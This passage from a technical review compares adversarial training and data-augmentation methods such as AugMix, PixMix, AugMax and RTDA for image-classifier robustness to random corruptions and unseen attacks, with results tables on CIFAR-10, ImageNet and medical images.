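| Contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | 39.1 | 7.8 |
| Elastic warping | 84.8 | 81.8 | 45.2 | 45.4 |
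| Pixelation | 74.0 | 85.3 | 44.8 | 53.4 |
| JPEG compression | 77.2 | 85.4 | 53.4 | 56.3 |

Adversarial training moved accuracy in the same direction in both studies on nine of the 13 corruptions. It helped with glass blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, and it hurt with fog, contrast, brightness, snow, defocus blur and motion blur. The studies differed mainly on noise, where the CIFAR-10 network gained 15 to 24 points and the ImageNet network lost 8 to 11.

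Fog and contrast, two of the 15 corruptions, account for about half of the accuracy that each adversarially trained ImageNet network lost on ImageNet-C. Without them, the ResNet-50's loss shrinks from 10.1 points to 6.2 and the ResNet-152's from 9.9 to 5.4.

On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network was 8 points less accurate than the ordinary one under the mildest contrast change, about the same gap as on clean pictures. Under the strongest change, the gap grew to 30 points (55.3% compared with 85.7%). A network trained on moderate Gaussian noise fell to 19.4%, so this weakness is not unique to adversarial training.

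Adversarial training may do poorly on fog and contrast changes because both fade the whole picture, and the training teaches the network to ignore faint differences. With an L∞ limit of 8/255, the attacker can darken one side of an edge by 8 brightness levels and brighten the other by 8, which erases any edge fainter than 16 levels. A network that learns not to rely on such edges has little information left to use when fog makes every edge faint.

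Clean accuracy explains much of the remaining gap. On unaltered pictures, Rusak and colleagues measured 60.5% accuracy for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 and 75.2% for the ordinary one, a difference of 14.7 points. The average difference on ImageNet-C was smaller, at 10.1 points, so the result is better evidence that the adversarially trained network is inaccurate than that it is unusually fragile.

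Rusak and colleagues also saw a conflict with Kang and colleagues' finding that adversarial training improved robustness to elastic warping and JPEG distortions. Both findings can be true because Kang and colleagues optimised their distortions against the network, whereas those in ImageNet-C are random. In the same way, the L2 network of 2023 can have both the highest UA2 and the highest mCE.

### How the size of the training limit changes the answer

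Neither study had varied ε. Both tested adversarially trained networks released by other researchers, who had chosen ε for robustness to attacks. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) argued that the choice of ε was why the literature had reached no consensus.

They trained ResNet-18s at a range of limits, on CIFAR-10 and on the same kind of 100-class ImageNet subset as Kang and colleagues. They found the training perturbations with a single gradient step, which is reliable when ε is small and only doubles the computation. For limits of 8/255 and above on CIFAR-10, they used ten PGD steps. The table lists their results beside the earlier ones, all as average accuracies over random corruptions, in percent.

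| Study | Test set | Network | Adversarial training | Ordinary | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues | CIFAR-10-C | Wide ResNet-28-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 76.3 | 80.9 |
| Kireev and colleagues | CIFAR-10-C | ResNet-18 | L∞, 8/255 | 74.5 | 73.8 |
| Kireev and colleagues | CIFAR-10-C | ResNet-18 | L∞, 1/255 | 74.5 | 82.7 |
| Kireev and colleagues | ImageNet-100-C | ResNet-18 | L∞, best limit | 47.5 | 47.7 |
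| Kireev and colleagues | ImageNet-100-C | ResNet-18 | L2, best limit | 47.5 | 48.4 |
| Rusak and colleagues | ImageNet-C | ResNet-50 | L∞, released network | 39.2 | 29.1 |
| Rusak and colleagues | ImageNet-C | ResNet-152 | L∞, released network | 45.0 | 35.0 |

Reducing the limit ε from 8/255 to 1/255 turned a loss of 0.7 points into a gain of 8.2, with the same network design and test set. A larger ε makes the network steadier but lowers its clean accuracy, and past some point the lost accuracy outweighs the added steadiness. Kang and colleagues had seen the same pattern on ImageNet-100.

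Adversarial training works best against random corruptions when the perturbation limit is very small. On CIFAR-10, the best L2 limit was 0.1, which lets each pixel value change by less than half a brightness step if the changes are spread evenly. On ImageNet-100, Kireev and colleagues searched L2 limits from 0.02 to 0.2 and found the best one within that range. It was therefore at least 25 times smaller than the limit of 5 that gave the highest UA2 among Lp-trained ResNet-50s. No single limit is best for both random corruptions and optimised attacks.

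The flat-boundary formula may help explain why training within a distance of 0.1 helps against corruptions that move a picture ten or more times as far. Under the formula, each unit of worst-case distance on CIFAR-10 corresponds to about 24 units of random noise. Kireev and colleagues suggest a similar mechanism but note that real corruptions are more varied than Gaussian noise.

The limit does not explain all the differences between results. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Ford and colleagues found a gain of 4.6 points, while Kireev and colleagues found a small loss. The sets of corruptions differ slightly, since Ford and colleagues included speckle noise and Gaussian blur but left out Gaussian noise and frost. On the 13 corruptions in both sets, however, Ford and colleagues still found a gain of 3.4 points. The larger network and different training settings are likelier causes, and Kireev and colleagues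 name both as reasons for the difference.

The gain also depends on the dataset. With the limit tuned for each case, L∞ training gained 8 points on CIFAR-10 but only 0.2 on ImageNet-100, which could be chance. The norm matters less, since L2 training beat L∞ training by 0.7 points on both. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training cut accuracy under random black pixels from 81.4% to 27.5%, although accuracy on clean digits fell by less than a point. They describe this network as an exception to their geometric account, because it can resist small changes by rounding every pixel towards black or white.

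Adversarial training also improved calibration, the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy, on CIFAR-10-C. The average mismatch fell from 16.6% with ordinary training to 10.8% with the best L∞ limit and 10.5% with the best L2 limit. On ImageNet-100-C, L2 training reduced it slightly, from 10.0% to 9.4%, but L∞ training raised it to 12.4%.

### Augmentation on the same corruptions

The comparison so far has been with ordinary training, which is easy to beat. Kireev and colleagues also trained networks with augmentation and tuned the main settings of each method. The table gives the accuracy of their ResNet-18s in percent. They chose the limits on the size of adversarial perturbations for accuracy on corruptions.

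| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 47.5 |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 93.3 | 82.7 | 86.5 | 47.7 |
| Adversarial, L2 | 93.6 | 83.4 | 86.3 | 48.4 |
| RLAT (perceptual) | 93.1 | 84.1 | 86.5 | 48.8 |
| Gaussian noise, every picture | 92.5 | 80.5 | 86.4 | 46.7 |
| Gaussian noise, half the pictures | 93.2 | 85.0 | 83.8 | 55.2 |
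| AugMix, no consistency loss | 95.0 | 86.6 | 86.7 | 52.3 |
| AugMix | 95.0 | 88.6 | 88.4 | 59.3 |

AugMix beat the best adversarial training on both datasets, by 4.5 points on CIFAR-10-C and 10.5 on ImageNet-100-C, and it was also more accurate on clean pictures. DeepAugment reached 85.3% on CIFAR-10-C, and Stylized ImageNet reached 53.7% on ImageNet-100-C. Adversarial training with a small limit is better than no defence, but it is a poor choice for someone who expects only random corruptions.

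Kireev and colleagues tuned every method on the same 15 corruptions they tested on, which is a problem if the corruptions are meant to be unseen. They got the same results when they chose the settings on separate validation corruptions. They also kept other augmentations that resemble the test corruptions out of the adversarial training runs. In the Gaussian noise rows, however, the test corruptions are not all unseen, because Gaussian noise is one of the 15.

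Those rows show a weakness of training on random changes. Noise with a fixed σ moves every CIFAR-10 picture by almost the same distance, about 2.8 for σ = 0.05. A network trained only on such pictures does best at that distance and worse on noisier or cleaner ones. On ImageNet-100, such a network did worse on the corruption test than one trained normally. Leaving half of the training pictures clean mostly fixes this. Adversarial training avoids this problem because the attacker may use any change up to the limit, so the training loss covers small changes as well as large ones.

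### A perceptual limit that is cheap to train

The RLAT row in the table is a variant that Kireev and colleagues designed. It builds on perceptual adversarial training (PAT), whose measure of visual difference is called LPIPS:

d(x, x′)² = the sum over layers l of α_l · ‖φ_l(x) − φ_l(x′)‖₂²

Here φ_l(x) is the list of activations that picture x produces at layer l, and α_l is the weight of that layer. Training within an LPIPS limit is slow because after each attack step the method has to bring the picture back within the limit, which is itself defined by a neural network.

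Relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT) drops the requirement that a real image could produce the changed activations. It uses a single gradient step to find the changes and adds them directly to the activations, keeping each within an L2 limit for its layer. Latent adversarial training, which Casper and colleagues later tested on held-out attacks, uses the same idea but changes the activations of only one layer.

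On CIFAR-10, RLAT took 1.8 hours to train, compared with 9.4 hours for the fast version of PAT, 1.3 for Lp adversarial training and 0.8 for ordinary training. On corrupted images, it was 0.7 points more accurate than L2 training on CIFAR-10-C and 0.4 points more accurate on ImageNet-100-C. These gains are small, and RLAT trails AugMix even when AugMix is trained without its consistency loss.

PAT shows the same reversal. On 100 ImageNet classes, it had a slightly higher UA2 than L2 training in the 2023 comparison. But on ImageNet-100-C, the released PAT network that Kireev and colleagues tested had 45.2% accuracy, below the 47.5% of their ordinary network. The PAT network's clean accuracy was only 71.5%, because its designers chose a large perturbation limit to protect it against unseen attacks.

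### Training on the worst kind of noise

Rusak and colleagues found a middle way between random and worst-case training. In their adversarial noise training, the adversary does not compute a change for each picture. It chooses a distribution of noise, and training then draws from that distribution at random. The method works as follows:

1. A small neural network, the generator, turns ordinary Gaussian noise into noise of another shape, scaled to a fixed L2 size.
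2. The generator trains to raise the classifier's loss, averaged over many pictures.
3. The classifier trains on batches in which half the pictures are clean, 30% carry noise from the current generator and 20% carry noise from earlier versions of it, so that it does not forget them.
4. At regular intervals, a new generator starts from scratch, in case the old one has stopped finding weaknesses.

In the first version, the noise at each pixel is independent of its neighbours, while in the second it can form patterns of up to three by three pixels, which look a little like snow.

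The second version reached 50.4% accuracy on ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50, compared with 39.2% for ordinary training, 45.2% for Stylized ImageNet and 48.3% for AugMix. Its clean accuracy was 76.1%, the same as for ordinary training. Its advantage over AugMix comes from the three noise corruptions. On the other twelve, it scored 47.0% and AugMix scored 50.4%.

Plain Gaussian noise did nearly as well. Fine-tuning with noise of σ = 0.5 added to half the images gave 49.4% on ImageNet-C and 47.1% on the twelve non-noise corruptions. Earlier researchers had reported little or no benefit from such training. Rusak and colleagues attribute the difference partly to tuning σ and partly to keeping half of each batch clean.

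These networks also gained a little robustness to attacks. Under an L∞ attack with a limit of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step, the ordinary ResNet-50 had 18.1% accuracy, the one trained on Gaussian noise 28.1% and the one trained on the first version of adversarial noise 28.6%. The adversarially trained network of Shafahi and colleagues had 58.5%, although its accuracy on ImageNet-C was 10 points below that of an ordinarily trained network.

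## Combining augmentation with adversarial training

Augmentation does better against random corruptions and adversarial training against optimised distortions, so a defender who expects both has a reason to combine the two methods. Their objectives are compatible, and a single training step can optimise for both.

### Augmenting first and attacking the result

The simplest combination makes the random change before the attack:

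minimise over θ: the average over (x, y), and over t drawn from T, of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, t(x) + δ, y) ]

For each picture, training then does the following:

1. It draws a random change t and applies it, which gives t(x). A method such as CutMix also blends the label at this point.
2. It starts δ at a random point within the limit and runs PGD on t(x) + δ to raise the loss.
3. After each PGD step it cuts δ back to the limit, which counts from the augmented picture and not from the original.
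4. It updates the weights on t(x) + δ.

In the earlier AugMix example, a pixel went from 120 to 137. With ε = 8, PGD could then move it anywhere between 129 and 145, whereas an attack on the original picture could move it anywhere between 112 and 128. The two ranges don't overlap, so in this step the network learns nothing about small changes to the original value. How often the network trains on small changes to original values depends on the augmentation. PixMix leaves one picture in ten unchanged, while CutMix leaves most of the pixels in the first photograph unchanged.

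Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image*, used this order for hyperspectral images, which record hundreds of narrow bands of light at each point instead of three colours. Their augmentation was RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen edits, here two in a row. They also added the loss on the unaltered picture, so that the original contributes to every update:

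L(f(x), y) + L(f(t(x) + δ), y)

### PixMix with L∞ training on CIFAR-10

Kaufmann and colleagues combined L∞ adversarial training with PixMix, which blends fractals and feature visualisations into the training images. They used the TRADES loss and tested the networks on the CIFAR-10 version of their benchmark, which has the same eight core attacks but adapts the settings to small images and uses 400 PGD steps per image instead of 740. They don't say which operation came first, but they probably augmented the images before attacking them, since augmentation normally happens as the training program loads each image.

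| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8 | 7.4 |
| PixMix, smaller network | 95.1 | 15.0 |
| L∞, ε = 4/255 | 89.3 | 37.3 |
| L∞, ε = 4/255, with PixMix | 91.4 | 45.1 |
| L∞, ε = 8/255 | 84.3 | 41.4 |
| L∞, ε = 8/255, with PixMix | 87.1 | 47.4 |

At the smaller ε, PixMix raised UA2 by 7.8 points and clean accuracy by 2.1 points. At the larger ε, it raised them by 6.0 and 2.8 points. Doubling ε without PixMix raised UA2 by 4.1 points but lowered clean accuracy by 5.0 points. The network with PixMix and the smaller ε therefore beat the plain network with the larger ε by 3.7 points of UA2 and 7.1 points of clean accuracy.

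Combining PixMix with L∞ training gains about as much as the two methods' separate gains added together. Ordinary training scored 7.4, PixMix alone scored 7.6 points more, and L∞ training at 4/255 scored 29.9 points more. Those figures sum to 44.9, and the combined network scored 45.1. At 8/255 the sum is 49.0 and the actual score was 47.4. Gains from combined methods don't always add up this way, since Kang and colleagues had gained almost nothing by adding L2 attacks to L∞ training. PixMix and L∞ training may protect against different distortions.

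These sums are rough, however. Kaufmann and colleagues tested PixMix alone on a Wide ResNet-40-2, which has about 2 million weights, but the adversarially trained networks were Wide ResNet-28-10s, which have about 36 million. The score for ordinary training also comes from a separate table. A larger network trained with PixMix alone might have scored higher than 15.0, and the gains would then overlap more than they seem to.

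Differences between runs are too small to explain the 6.0 points that PixMix added. Three tables in the same paper include a network trained with L∞ at 8/255, with UA2 scores of 41.4, 41.5 and 39.8, a spread of 1.7 points.

The tables give only the average over the eight attacks for these networks, so the source of the gain is unclear. PixMix may have helped only against Wood, Kaleidoscope and Gabor, which cover the picture with a pattern much as PixMix does. The average rose by 7.8 points, or about 62 points summed over the eight attacks, so a gain of about 21 points on each of these three could account for all of it, with no improvement on warping or snow. It is equally plausible that the more varied pictures reduced overfitting, which would help against every attack and would also explain the better clean accuracy. Scores for each attack would help to separate the two explanations.

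CIFAR-10 is also an easy dataset on which to look for such gains. Plain L∞ training scores about three times as high there as the best Lp-trained ResNet-50 did on ImageNet. Kaufmann and colleagues have no ImageNet score for the combination.

### Generated images and Meta Noise Generation

The same benchmark includes two other additions to adversarial training. One is more training data from CIFAR-10-50M, a set of 50 million pictures generated by a diffusion model, which is a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic pictures. CIFAR-10 itself has only 50,000 training pictures. The other addition is Meta Noise Generation, by Divyam Madaan, Jinwoo Shin and Sung Ju Hwang (2021), in which a second network learns to produce the training perturbations that best protect the classifier against several Lp attacks at once.

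| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| L∞, ε = 8/255 | 86.5 | 39.8 |
| L2, ε = 1 | 82.3 | 45.8 |
| L2, ε = 2, as printed | 95.5 | 21.4 |
| Meta Noise Generation | 88.9 | 51.1 |
| L2, ε = 0.5, generated images | 95.2 | 51.2 |
| L∞, ε = 4/255, generated images | 92.4 | 51.5 |

L∞ adversarial training at 4/255 gave a UA2 of 37.3 on its own, 45.1 with PixMix and 51.5 with generated images. The L2 network trained on generated images had a UA2 of 51.2, and its clean accuracy was only 0.6 points lower than with ordinary training. But Kaufmann and colleagues took the networks trained on generated images from earlier work, so other training settings may differ as well as the data.

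According to their main text, Meta Noise Generation raised UA2 from 21.4, the score of the best Lp baseline, to 51.1. The 21.4 comes from the L2 network with a limit of 2, which is a weak baseline. L∞ training scored 39.8 in the same table, so the gain over it is 11.3 points, the figure given in the appendix. L2 training with a limit of 1 scored 45.8 in another table, which reduces the gain to 5.3 points. The row for the limit of 2 probably contains an error, because a larger limit should lower clean accuracy, yet this network is 13.2 points more accurate on clean pictures than the one with a limit of 1.

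The PixMix result also looks more modest beside the strong L2 baseline. L∞ training at 8/255 with PixMix scored 47.4, only 1.6 points above L2 training alone, although its clean accuracy was 4.8 points higher. No network in the tables combines PixMix with L2 training or with generated images. PixMix would add little to 50 million generated images if it helps mainly by reducing overfitting, which they already do, but the gains should still add up if it helps mainly with overlays.

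### AugMax: letting the attacker choose the blend

Another way to combine the two methods is to keep AugMix's edits but let an adversary choose how to mix them. Wang, Xiao and colleagues, who proposed this in *AugMax* (NeurIPS 2021), argued that good training pictures should be both varied and hard. To illustrate this, they plotted the features that a CIFAR-10 network computes for 300 pictures from each of three classes. AugMix spread each class over a wider region but put few pictures near the class boundaries. PGD pushed the pictures to the boundaries but crowded them into a small region.

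AugMax builds a training picture as follows:

1. It draws three chains of random edits, exactly as AugMix does, and applies them to the original picture.
2. It gives each chain a score, p₁, p₂ and p₃, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 with the softmax function, w_i = exp(p_i) / [exp(p₁) + exp(p₂) + exp(p₃)].
3. It blends the three results with these weights, then blends the mixture with the original in a proportion m between 0 and 1.
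4. It runs the blend through the network and works backwards to find how the loss depends on m and the three scores.
5. It moves all four numbers in the direction that raises the loss, and trains on the resulting picture.

In the earlier example, the three chains gave one pixel the values 200, 64 and 143. When all three scores are 0, each chain has a weight of one third and the mixed pixel is 136. If rotation, which produced the 200, harms the network's prediction most, the attack might raise that chain's score to 1. Its weight then rises to 0.58, the other two fall to 0.21 each, and the pixel becomes 159.

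AugMax's attacker controls four numbers per picture, whereas a PGD attacker controls 3,072 on CIFAR-10 and 150,528 on ImageNet. The result is always a blend of the original and three edited copies, so it can't contain the fine, noise-like pattern of an ordinary adversarial example. AugMax also takes less time to train. On ImageNet, it takes about 1.5 times as long as AugMix, while Wang and colleagues put traditional adversarial training at about ten times.

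The training loss uses the label on the attacked picture x*, which AugMix does not do with its copies:

½ · [ L(f(x*), y) + L(f(x), y) ] + λ · JS(f(x); f(x̃); f(x*))

Here x̃ is another augmented copy, and JS is AugMix's penalty for disagreement between the three predictions.

Replacing AugMix with AugMax in this way brought only a marginal improvement. Wang and colleagues attributed this to the greater variety of the pictures, which makes the network's features harder to normalise. Most networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each feature by its average and spread over a batch of pictures. Wang and colleagues replaced it with a layer called DuBIN. It sends half the features through instance normalisation, which rescales each picture separately, and the other half through batch normalisation with separate statistics for clean and AugMax pictures. With this layer, AugMax beat the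 best earlier results by 3.03 points on CIFAR-10-C, 3.49 on CIFAR-100-C, 1.82 on Tiny ImageNet-C and 0.71 on ImageNet-C.

Part of the gain therefore comes from the normalisation layer rather than the adversary. The gain is also smallest on ImageNet-C, the hardest of the four sets. All four sets consist of random corruptions, and there is little reason to expect the same protection against snowflakes or polygons that PGD adjusts one by one, because AugMax never trains on distortions optimised that finely.

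Researchers have also applied the idea to other augmentations. Wang and colleagues mention MaxUp, which picks the worst blending weights in Mixup, and AdversarialAugment, which optimises the changes to an image-to-image network instead of making them at random, as DeepAugment does.

### An adversarial picture inside the consistency loss

AugMix's consistency loss compares the original with two augmented copies. In 2022, Josué Martínez-Martínez and Olivia Brown replaced one of the copies with an adversarial example and named the result RobustAugMix:

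L(f(x), y) + λ · JS( f(x); f(t(x)); f(x + δ*) )

For each picture, the method draws one AugMix copy t(x), runs PGD on the original to find δ*, and applies the penalty to the three predictions. Unlike in the first approach, the attack starts from the original picture, so each update covers the neighbourhood of the original and the augmented copy itself, but not the neighbourhood of the augmented copy.

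Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, reported that RobustAugMix gives up some accuracy under attack to keep its clean accuracy. The formula suggests that this happens because the label is applied only to the clean picture, while the adversarial example affects the loss only through JS, which has an upper limit. If a network with two classes gives the true class 90% on the original and on the augmented copy, but 1% on the adversarial example, JS is 0.44. If the 1% drops to 0.01%, JS rises only to 0.46, while the cross-entropy on the adversarial example would double from 4.6 to 9.2. The limit on JS therefore prevents a successful attack from dominating training, as it does for a badly garbled copy in AugMix.

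Their 2025 variant, robust training with data augmentation (RTDA), moves the label to the adversarial example and leaves the rest alone:

L(f(x + δ*), y) + λ · JS( f(x); f(t(x)); f(x + δ*) )

They compared the two with ordinary training, adversarial training, AugMix and two simpler methods on 6,432 chest X-rays, 9,173 mammograms and 3,119 frames of lung ultrasound. They trained five networks per method, using seven PGD steps, and attacked them with twenty. They measured performance on images with altered contrast using the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the true outcome (lower is better).

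On the X-rays, RTDA withstood attacks better than AugMix and RobustAugMix, but plain adversarial training beat it by 3 to 5 points at the larger attack sizes. Unlike adversarial training, RTDA also kept a low Brier score when the contrast changed. On ultrasound, its accuracy under the strongest attack was above 70%, compared with around 30% for RobustAugMix, but it lost some clean accuracy, and AugMix and RobustAugMix handled the contrast changes better. RTDA usually wasn't the best method on either test, but it is a useful compromise for someone who needs both kinds of protection.

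On the mammograms, RTDA beat every other method, including adversarial training, up to an attack size of 8. This result is less convincing than it looks, because attacks in training were limited to a size of only 0.15 and even the ordinary network kept at least 50% accuracy on this two-class task up to a size of about 5. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues suggest that attacks are harder to compute on images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. If so, twenty PGD steps may have missed many adversarial examples, and a stronger attack such as AutoAttack could change the ranking of the methods.

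The contrast test also provides little evidence about unseen distortions, because the networks trained with augmentation had seen the same contrast changes during training, while the ordinary and adversarially trained networks had not.

### Which augmentations help during adversarial training

The augmentations that work best in ordinary training don't always help once PGD attacks the augmented pictures. Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, added CutMix, Mixup and RandAugment in turn to L∞ adversarial training at 8/255. Their main network was ViT-B, a vision transformer pretrained on ordinary ImageNet pictures. It cuts a picture into square patches and computes how they relate to one another.

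On CIFAR-10, CutMix and Mixup, used separately or together, raised a transformer's accuracy under 20-step PGD, while RandAugment lowered it. The same happened with another transformer, Swin-B, on Imagenette. Mo and colleagues concluded that RandAugment makes the images too difficult for a network that must also withstand attacks.

The benefit of CutMix and Mixup is small under AutoAttack, a stronger test. Mo and colleagues used both by default in their later experiments, so their tables allow a rough comparison with simple crops and flips. ViT-B's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.3% to 49.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 64.2% to 67.0% on Imagenette, while Swin-B's rose by 1.6 and 0.6 points, respectively. ViT-B's clean accuracy fell by 2.4 points on CIFAR-10 but rose by 2.0 on Imagenette.

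The hyperspectral experiments of Zhang and colleagues gave almost the opposite ranking. Mixup, Cutout, CutMix and AugMix were unsatisfactory, while RandAugment improved both clean accuracy and accuracy under L∞ attacks on all four datasets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that blending and cutting break up the smooth spatial structure of hyperspectral images. They also left out edits that don't suit this data, such as posterising and solarising, so their RandAugment was milder than usual. All their attacks stayed within the L∞ limit used in training, 8/255, so the experiments showed better protection against the expected attack but didn't test protection against unseen ones.

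According to Mo and colleagues, most advanced augmentations improve adversarial training of convolutional networks only if the weights are also averaged over many updates. Transformers benefited from CutMix and Mixup without this averaging.

### Light or heavy augmentation on ImageNet

On ImageNet, researchers disagreed about whether adversarial training could work with strong augmentation at all. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2023), which centres on a transformer design called XCiT, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal recommended weak augmentation, consisting of random crops, horizontal flips and small colour changes. Their recipe also raises ε gradually at the start of training and applies a large weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. They reported that training ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, failed outright with heavy augmentation.

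Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, attributed such failures to the network's initial weights. Training a ConvNeXt from random weights with heavy augmentation failed for them too. When they started from a network already trained to classify clean images, they could use heavy augmentation from the first epoch. Their heavy recipe combines RandAugment, CutMix, Mixup and random erasing, which blanks out rectangles, with weight averaging. The averaging had little or no effect on robustness, so it does not explain why augmentation worked for their convolutional networks.

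They trained only against L∞ changes of at most 4/255, with two attack steps, and tested on 5,000 ImageNet images with AutoAttack. They also tested against two norms they had not trained on, L2 with a limit of 2 and L1 with a limit of 75. The L2 limit lets the attacker change every value by about 1.3/255 if the change is spread evenly. The L1 limit lets the attacker change 75 values from 0 to 1.

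The table shows accuracy in percent with random crops and with the heavy recipe in their place. All networks started from clean pre-training and had 50 epochs of adversarial training. Isotropic ConvNeXt keeps the same resolution throughout, as a transformer does. A convolutional stem uses several small overlapping filters instead of the usual first layer, which cuts the picture into separate patches.

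| Network | Clean | L∞, used in training | L2, not used | L1, not used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 69.4 → 71.0 | 41.6 → 46.5 | 42.4 → 38.1 | 18.9 → 14.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 69.1 → 69.1 | 42.2 → 47.5 | 42.4 → 47.8 | 19.7 → 24.6 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 68.0 → 64.5 | 38.9 → 38.5 | 38.3 → 36.5 | 17.0 → 17.7 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, convolutional stem | 69.5 → 69.5 | 41.8 → 42.1 | 46.2 → 47.2 | 26.9 → 28.9 |
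| ViT-S | 66.8 → 65.2 | 39.1 → 39.2 | 34.5 → 37.3 | 12.6 → 16.2 |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 71.2 → 69.9 | 44.3 → 44.0 | 47.1 → 47.1 | 23.2 → 25.9 |

Heavy augmentation clearly improved L∞ robustness only in the two ConvNeXt-T networks, by about 5 points each. In the other four, the change was at most 0.4 points. Singh and colleagues say these networks need longer training to benefit, and with 300 epochs their L∞ accuracy did rise by another 3.8 to 5.7 points. But they did not train for 300 epochs with light augmentation, so it is unclear how much of that rise depends on heavy augmentation.

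They also compared three levels of augmentation on two networks with convolutional stems. The middle level consists of the crops, flips and colour changes from Debenedetti and colleagues.

| Augmentation | ViT-S: clean | ViT-S: L∞ | ViT-S: L1 | ConvNeXt-T: clean | ConvNeXt-T: L∞ | ConvNeXt-T: L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops only | 71.2 | 44.3 | 23.2 | 69.1 | 42.2 | 19.7 |
| Crops, flips, colour | 70.1 | 43.6 | 23.4 | 70.2 | 45.3 | 19.6 |
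| Heavy | 69.9 | 44.0 | 25.9 | 69.1 | 47.5 | 24.6 |

For the ConvNeXt, each increase in augmentation improved L∞ robustness. The ViT's three L∞ scores are within 0.7 points of one another, about the difference that chance can produce with 5,000 test images. Recommending the light recipe for small transformers was therefore reasonable, but the heavy recipe is better for ConvNeXt as long as training starts from a good network trained on clean images.

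### Robustness to norms outside training

The L∞ robustness gained from heavy augmentation did not reliably transfer to other norms. In a 50-epoch comparison on the standard ConvNeXt-T, heavy augmentation raised L∞ accuracy by 4.9 points but lowered accuracy under L2 and L1 attacks by 4.3 and 4.0 points. Two separately trained models show the same pattern. The released ConvNeXt-T that Debenedetti and colleagues trained with light augmentation has 44.4% accuracy under L∞, 45.3% under L2 and 21.8% under L1. Singh and colleagues trained the same design with heavy augmentation for 300 epochs and got 48.6%, 38.0% and 14.9%. These two models also differ in training length and number of attack steps, but the 50-epoch comparison held both fixed and still showed lower L2 and L1 accuracy.

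With the convolutional stem, the loss became a gain of about 5 points on every norm. Singh and colleagues do not explain why changing the first layer has this effect. The stem and clean pre-training also improved accuracy on the unseen norms more than augmentation did. ConvNeXt-T trained from random weights with crops only reached 28.9% L2 accuracy. Adding the stem raised this to 40.2%, and clean pre-training without the stem raised it to 42.4%.

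Longer training also improved accuracy mainly for the norm used in training, L∞. Training for 300 epochs instead of 50 raised L∞ accuracy in all six networks, by 2.0 to 5.7 points, but raised L2 accuracy by more than 1 point in only two and lowered L1 accuracy in four. Kang and colleagues had seen a similar difference between norms when they raised the L∞ limit on ImageNet-100.

Choosing a network by its L∞ accuracy can favour one that transfers less well to L2 and L1 perturbations. Among the large networks that Singh and colleagues trained for 250 epochs with heavy augmentation and a convolutional stem, ConvNeXt-B was more accurate than ViT-B under L∞ (56.1% against 54.7%) but less accurate under L2 (49.1% against 56.3%) and L1 (23.3% against 32.1%).

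## What changes as models grow

Most of the ImageNet comparisons so far used ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters (the weights that training adjusts). Newer classifiers are often several times larger and are trained differently. In 2023, Kaufmann and colleagues also ran their eight core attacks on a range of these networks, mostly ones that other researchers had trained and released.

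### Larger networks without adversarial training

ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022, comes in several sizes. Its successor, ConvNeXt-V2, adds a new normalisation layer and a first stage of self-supervised training, in which the network learns to reconstruct hidden parts of pictures without labels. None of the networks in this table had adversarial training. Clean accuracy and UA2 are in percent.

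| Parameters (millions) | ConvNeXt: clean | ConvNeXt: UA2 | ConvNeXt-V2: clean | ConvNeXt-V2: UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 82.1 | 5.1 | 83.0 | 9.8 |
| 89 | 83.8 | 9.7 | 84.9 | 14.9 |
| 198 | 84.3 | 10.6 | 85.8 | 19.1 |

A sevenfold increase in size roughly doubled UA2 for both ConvNeXt and ConvNeXt-V2, while clean accuracy rose by less than 3 points. The original ConvNeXt gained 5.5 points of UA2, only 0.9 of them beyond 89 million parameters. ConvNeXt-V2 kept improving, and at 198 million parameters it was 8.5 points ahead of the original. That lead is larger than the original's total gain, so the way a network learns matters at least as much as its size in this range.

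ConvNeXt-V2 also eventually stops improving. Its "huge" version, with about 660 million parameters, has a UA2 of 17.7, which is 1.4 points below the 198-million-parameter network. (The study's main text lists 19.1 for the huge version, probably by confusing the two.) Training the 198-million-parameter network on ImageNet-22K as well, a set of about 14 million pictures, raised clean accuracy by 1.5 points but UA2 by only 0.1, to 19.2.

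The smallest ConvNeXt is about as large as ResNet-50 but scores 5.1 to ResNet-50's 1.6, so size cannot explain the difference. Augmentation probably explains it. The standard ConvNeXt recipe includes CutMix, Mixup, RandAugment and random erasing, and a ResNet-50 with CutMix alone reached 6.1. Unlike the plain ResNet-50, a modern network without adversarial training is therefore already defended by heavy augmentation.

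### Adversarial training on ResNet-50 and on ConvNeXt-base

Kaufmann and colleagues list two larger networks with L∞ adversarial training at 4/255. ConvNeXt-base has a UA2 of 22.3, and ViT-base, a vision transformer of similar size, has 25.8. The 89-million-parameter network in the table above is also a ConvNeXt-base, but without adversarial training, so its score can be compared with the 22.3. ResNet-50 can be compared in the same way at the same limit.

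| | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-base |
|---|---|---|
| UA2, ordinary training (%) | 1.6 | 9.7 |
| UA2, adversarial training (%) | 7.9 | 22.3 |
| Gain in UA2 (points) | 6.3 | 12.6 |
| Ratio of the two UA2 scores | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| Clean accuracy, ordinary training (%) | 76.1 | 83.8 |
| Clean accuracy, adversarial training (%) | 63.9 | 76.1 |
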